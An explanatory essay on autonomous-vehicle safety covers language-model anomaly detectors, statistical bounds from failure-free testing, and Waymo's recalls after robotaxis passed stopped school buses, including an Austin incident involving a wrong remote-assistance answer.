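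As with the dashcam detectors, the threshold has to be strict. If one familiar image in 1,000 exceeds it, a detector that checks ten images a second will raise 36 false alarms an hour, many of them in bursts.

A more basic problem is that unfamiliarity is different from danger. A person in a dinosaur costume on the pavement is unfamiliar but probably harmless. The street outside the school in Santa Monica was dangerous, but it contained only a queue of cars, a crossing guard and some children, which Waymo's cars encounter regularly. A detector that looks for unfamiliar images would probably not have raised an alarm.

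Driving models can also fail when familiar objects appear in an unusual arrangement. For example, a car may brake on a motorway for traffic lights that a lorry is carrying to a building site. A detector that scores each object separately will miss the problem, because lorries and traffic lights are both common in the training data.

Flagging every new combination wouldn't work either. With 100 kinds of object, there are 161,700 possible groups of three. Even a large dataset will lack many of these, and most of the missing ones are harmless. To tell which combinations are dangerous, a system needs some knowledge of how the objects affect one another.

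### A fast alarm and a slower check

A language model may have that knowledge, but it can be too slow to consult on every image. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) therefore combined a fast detector with a slower check:

1. A language model converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers, which takes much less time than writing an answer.
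2. The detector compares these numbers with stored ones from normal operation. If nothing stored is similar enough, it raises an alarm.
3. The alarm triggers a larger language model, which works out whether the anomaly matters and chooses a fallback action if it does.
4. While the larger model is working, the planner follows only paths from which every fallback action is still possible.

The last step makes the delay manageable. Suppose the larger model needs two seconds and the fallback is to stop. With the braking figures used earlier, a car at 50 km/h would travel 28 metres while waiting and another 19 metres while stopping, so it would need 47 metres of clear road. At 30 km/h, it would need about 25 metres. A planner that accounts for this will slow the car as soon as the alarm sounds if there isn't enough room.

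Sinha and colleagues found that the fast detector identified anomalies better than GPT models that reasoned in text, even when it used a fairly small language model. Because the detector compares descriptions of whole scenes, it can also detect some strange arrangements of ordinary objects. But the larger model checks only the scenes that the detector flags, so it can't catch hazards the detector misses.

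FORTRESS, a later system by Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), does some of the slow reasoning in advance. While conditions are normal, its slower models identify safe places to go and ways that things could go wrong. When an alarm comes, a fast planner can use those answers at once. This helps only if the answers cover the kind of trouble that occurs, a limit that *Language as Cost* shares.

Alpamayo-R1 reasons every time it plans a path. It keeps its explanations to about 40 tokens (short pieces of text), which take 70 milliseconds of the 99 it needs in total. That is over 20 times faster than the full answer from the larger PR-Reasoner model, although Nvidia measured Alpamayo-R1's time on a powerful workstation graphics card. Its researchers suggest that a future version could reason only when a scene is ambiguous or dangerous. They cite AdaThinkDrive, which uses reinforcement learning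 to learn when written reasoning is worth the time. Speed remains a concern for larger models, and Nvidia's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) is about running them in a car.

All these designs depend on the slower model being reliable in unfamiliar scenes, which the Bangladeshi results give reason to doubt. If a detector correctly flagged a street as unfamiliar and passed the scene to MiniCPM, that model would probably report a risk whether or not there was one. The car would drive cautiously, but the second check would add little.

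### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose a model passes every test. How often could it still fail on the road? If each trial has a probability p of failure and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

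p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the rule of three gives 3/n as the upper 95% confidence bound on the true failure rate. If the true rate were above 3/n, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 75 scenes (the size of Nvidia's simulation test) | 1 in 25 |
| 1,505 scenes (the size of the WOD-E2E test set) | 1 in 500 |
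| 300,000 drives past a school | 1 in 100,000 |
| 300 million miles | 1 per 100 million miles |

A model with a perfect result in Nvidia's simulation could therefore still fail in one difficult scene out of 25. InternVL recognized none of the 58 high-severity scenes in Bangladesh, so by the same rule it would probably recognize fewer than about 5% of similar scenes.

The last row shows why road testing alone is a slow way to prove safety. American drivers have a little more than one road death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 300 million miles without a death to show that it does better. Waymo's cars have driven close to that distance, with 271.3 million driverless miles. For any kind of harm that never happened in those miles, the upper bound on its rate would be about one per 90 million miles. The rule doesn't apply to pedestrian injuries, because some of the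 cars' crashes did injure pedestrians.

Testing on selected rare scenes is much more efficient than testing through ordinary driving. Xu and colleagues' scenes make up about one mile in 3,100. If each such mile contains one difficult scene, the 1,505 test scenes include as many as a car would meet in about 4.7 million miles of ordinary driving. But passing them doesn't measure how a model handles hazards that the search didn't find. Generated scenes can add more trials, but they have the same limit.

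The trials also have to be independent, and driving tests often aren't. Suppose a company runs 1,000 simulations on 20 street layouts, and whether the car fails depends only on the layout. The company has effectively run 20 trials, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 14% rather than 0.3%. Running the same scenes again with different weather or slightly different speeds helps only if those changes affect whether the car fails.

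A software update raises a similar problem, because miles driven with the old version are good evidence about the new one only if the update didn't change the relevant behaviour, which is hard to establish for a large neural network. A low average failure rate can also hide a high one in a particular situation, as Waymo found when its cars' behaviour around stopped school buses led to a recall.

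## Waymo robotaxis that pass stopped school buses

The school-bus recall concerned a situation that is common and easy to see. When an American school bus stops for children, its driver turns on flashing red lights and swings out a stop sign from the side of the bus. All 50 states require other drivers to stop, according to NHTSA figures in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

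The lights and the arm are a precursor, a sign that a child may be about to cross. She may come from in front of the bus, which hides her from traffic coming up behind. With most precursors, a driver has to judge how likely the hazard is and how much to slow down. With school buses, the law requires drivers to wait even if they see no child, so a planner doesn't need to estimate how likely one is to cross. It has to recognize the signals, stop the car and keep it stopped.

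The rule against passing stopped school buses matters most when the road looks clear. Cameras on buses in Austin, Texas, recorded at least 22 Waymo passes, with children visible in seven, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the company says its cars' pedestrian-detection sensors still worked fully as the cars drove past. Those sensors help a child in view, but a child behind the bus would be hidden from them, as the girl in Santa Monica was.

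### From Atlanta to a second federal inquiry

The first case to draw federal attention was in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless car that came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. A local television station broadcast video of the incident.

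| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | The Atlanta incident |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens its first investigation |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs corrected software on all affected cars |
| 20 November 2025 | Austin's school district reports 19 passes since the school year began |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo in Austin passes a bus after a remote worker gives a wrong answer |
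| 23 January 2026 | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into 2,895 vehicles |

Waymo's cars already had the new software when the company filed the recall. NHTSA opened a query, RQ26006, to assess whether that software was an adequate remedy. The Straits Times reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete.

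It isn't clear how many incidents that means, because NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing. The post also notes that a query is not a finding that the repair failed.

### What the first repair fixed

Waymo traced the problem to two parts of its software. One keeps the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The other predicts what other road users intend to do, and Waymo changed it in a release dated 20 August 2025. After that change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off to clear the road.

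A Waymo car could recognize the bus and stop correctly, then break the law by moving again, because its software prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped. The fix reversed that priority and included other changes to how the cars behave around school buses.

This fault can't explain even all the incidents before the repair. The recall report links it to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had counted 19 passes by 20 November. Atlanta's schools count cases from as early as May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), but Waymo says the fault first appeared with the August release. Austin's head of school transport also said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that some cars didn't stop at all, while the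 recall covers cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then went on.

The district complained in its letter of 20 November that five passes had occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November to say that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the repair, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. The later incidents are better evidence. CBS News reports one on 1 December, FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists others on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, and the NTSB mentions another on 14 January. (13 December was a Saturday, so that date may be wrong.)

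That makes six incidents in roughly five and a half weeks of term, allowing for holidays. Austin ISD, the school district, had put the earlier average at 1.5 a week. At that rate there would have been about eight in the same period, so the drop to six could easily be chance.

### One bus, six vehicles

The best-documented of these incidents happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in clear weather and daylight. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a westbound bus had stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out.

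1. An empty Waymo, heading east, was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
3. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistance worker: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right.
5. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and a car behind it followed.

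Five of the six vehicles that passed therefore had human drivers. Nobody crashed.

The manoeuvre may not have been very dangerous by the passing condition for a parked van, because the road was wide. Two lanes separated the bus from the Waymo's lane, which is about 7 metres if they were of ordinary width. A running child would need 2.5 seconds to cross that gap, so a car could pass at up to 58 km/h and still stop in time. The speed limit was slightly lower, at 35 mph (56 km/h).

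But that calculation assumes the Waymo's sensors could see the whole gap. If another car were passing next to the bus, the blind spot could start halfway across, and the highest safe speed would fall to about 22 km/h. The law requires a stop in either case, so the planner does not need to calculate a safe passing speed.

### Perception, rule or human answer?

The car stopped before any other vehicle, so its software had probably recognized the bus, but the software was less certain about the signals. Waymo may have already suspected a perception problem, since it had met the school district in December to review data on "various light patterns and conditions" (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). The district provided seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Strobing lights are dark for part of each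 cycle, so a single camera image can show them unlit. Nothing published shows that this caused the car's error, and it wouldn't explain why the car missed two extended stop arms.

The rule for acting on the worker's answer also failed. When the car moved off, its software either had still not detected the stop arms or had detected them but given the worker's answer priority. The second fault would be much like the one in the recall, except that a different instruction overrode the requirement to wait. The NTSB has not said which fault occurred.

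The human worker's answer was wrong, but the reason is unknown. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't describe what the worker could see, how clear the picture was or how long the worker had to look at it. Four cars had already driven past the bus. If the worker saw them pass, that would have suggested that the signals were off. Inferring the signals' state from other drivers' behavior is risky when many drivers illegally pass school buses.

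Any one of these safeguards could have kept the car from moving, but they may not have been independent. If the worker was looking at the same camera images that were inconclusive for the software, the worker had the same poor evidence to go on.

### How much should a human's "no" count?

Requesting human help is a sensible response to uncertainty, particularly when the car has already stopped and can wait. This resembles systems in which a fast detector flags an unfamiliar scene for a slower model to check, except that here a person does the checking. The NTSB defines remote assistance as information or advice, so the car's software still determines how much weight to give it.

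Bayes' rule shows why the car's own estimate should still matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a remote worker answers "no" 5% of the time when a bus's signals are on and 98% of the time when they are off. A "no" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.98, or about 0.05.

| Car's estimate that the signals are on | Estimate after the worker answers "no" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 31% |
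| 99% | 83% |

A car that is fairly sure it sees a stop arm should therefore stay stopped, even though the worker is right far more often than not. Staying may be better at 4.9% too, because a school bus usually drives off within about a minute. The software could accept a "yes" immediately but require a second worker to confirm a "no".

Waiting can sometimes be disruptive. Lung and Carlson recall that in December 2025 Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic in San Francisco when a power failure put out the traffic lights. A car would also get stuck if it waited for a bus to leave when the bus was parked for the day with its signals off. A human answer is useful in that case.

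Almost six weeks before the incident, NHTSA told Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria by which the software or the remote worker may decide that a car can proceed (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). It also asked for video of any remote assistance in each incident.

### Repairing failures one at a time

The August release shows how fixing or improving one part of the software can cause problems in another. The feature for priority vehicles was already in the software and apparently did not have this effect until Waymo changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour. Testing each feature separately could easily have missed the problem.

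Waymo has had a similar problem with closed freeway lanes. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 vehicles that might drive into construction zones, after at least 13 incidents, and kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). The cars were back on freeways by October. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, followed by a recall of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo has again taken its cars off freeways.

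The other recall that day was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled them to. In both faults, the car stopped and then moved too soon. They may not share a cause, but the similarity is a reason to test how the software decides that any temporary requirement to stop has ended, as well as to correct its behaviour around buses.

The Austin school district asked Waymo to suspend service from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused and kept its cars on the road while it worked on the school bus problem. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects that this continued to put children in avoidable danger after at least two repairs had failed. Waymo replies that none of the incidents involved a collision and that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. Koopman's objection has some force, because Waymo's withdrawal from freeways shows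 that it can restrict service when it isn't confident in a repair.

There is also evidence that the later repairs worked. Waymo told Reuters in November 2026 that it had received no school-bus citations since March. If that covers about 20 weeks of term, the upper bound on the citation rate by the rule of three is 3/20, or 0.15 a week, which is a tenth of the rate in Austin the previous autumn. The lack of citations is compatible with NHTSA's finding, because the incidents after the repair could all have happened by March.

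However, the claim comes from Waymo, and a pass leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, but passes in cities without them could go unnoticed. Waymo hasn't said what it changed after November 2025, and the causes of the later incidents remain unknown. NHTSA's query is meant to establish them. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the January incident.

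### The missing rate per encounter

Waymo says its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*), but the 1.5 violations a week are from Austin alone. If there were 3,000 encounters a week nationally and a tenth took place in Austin, the failure rate there would be one in 200. Dividing Austin's violations by the national total would give one in 2,000. An "encounter" might also include a bus that was moving or had its signals off.

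There is also no published figure that shows whether Waymo's cars did better than human drivers. Austin had recorded 24 Waymo violations by mid-January, and the school district's cameras now catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. If human violations were spread evenly over the year, Waymo's cars accounted for roughly one violation in 150. They did better than human drivers only if they made up more than one in 150 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus.

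An Austin police official told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the people who received a citation did not receive a second one. Waymo had 24, but its fleet probably meets far more stopped school buses than any one of those people does. A fairer test would compare violations per stopped bus before and after each repair. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus.
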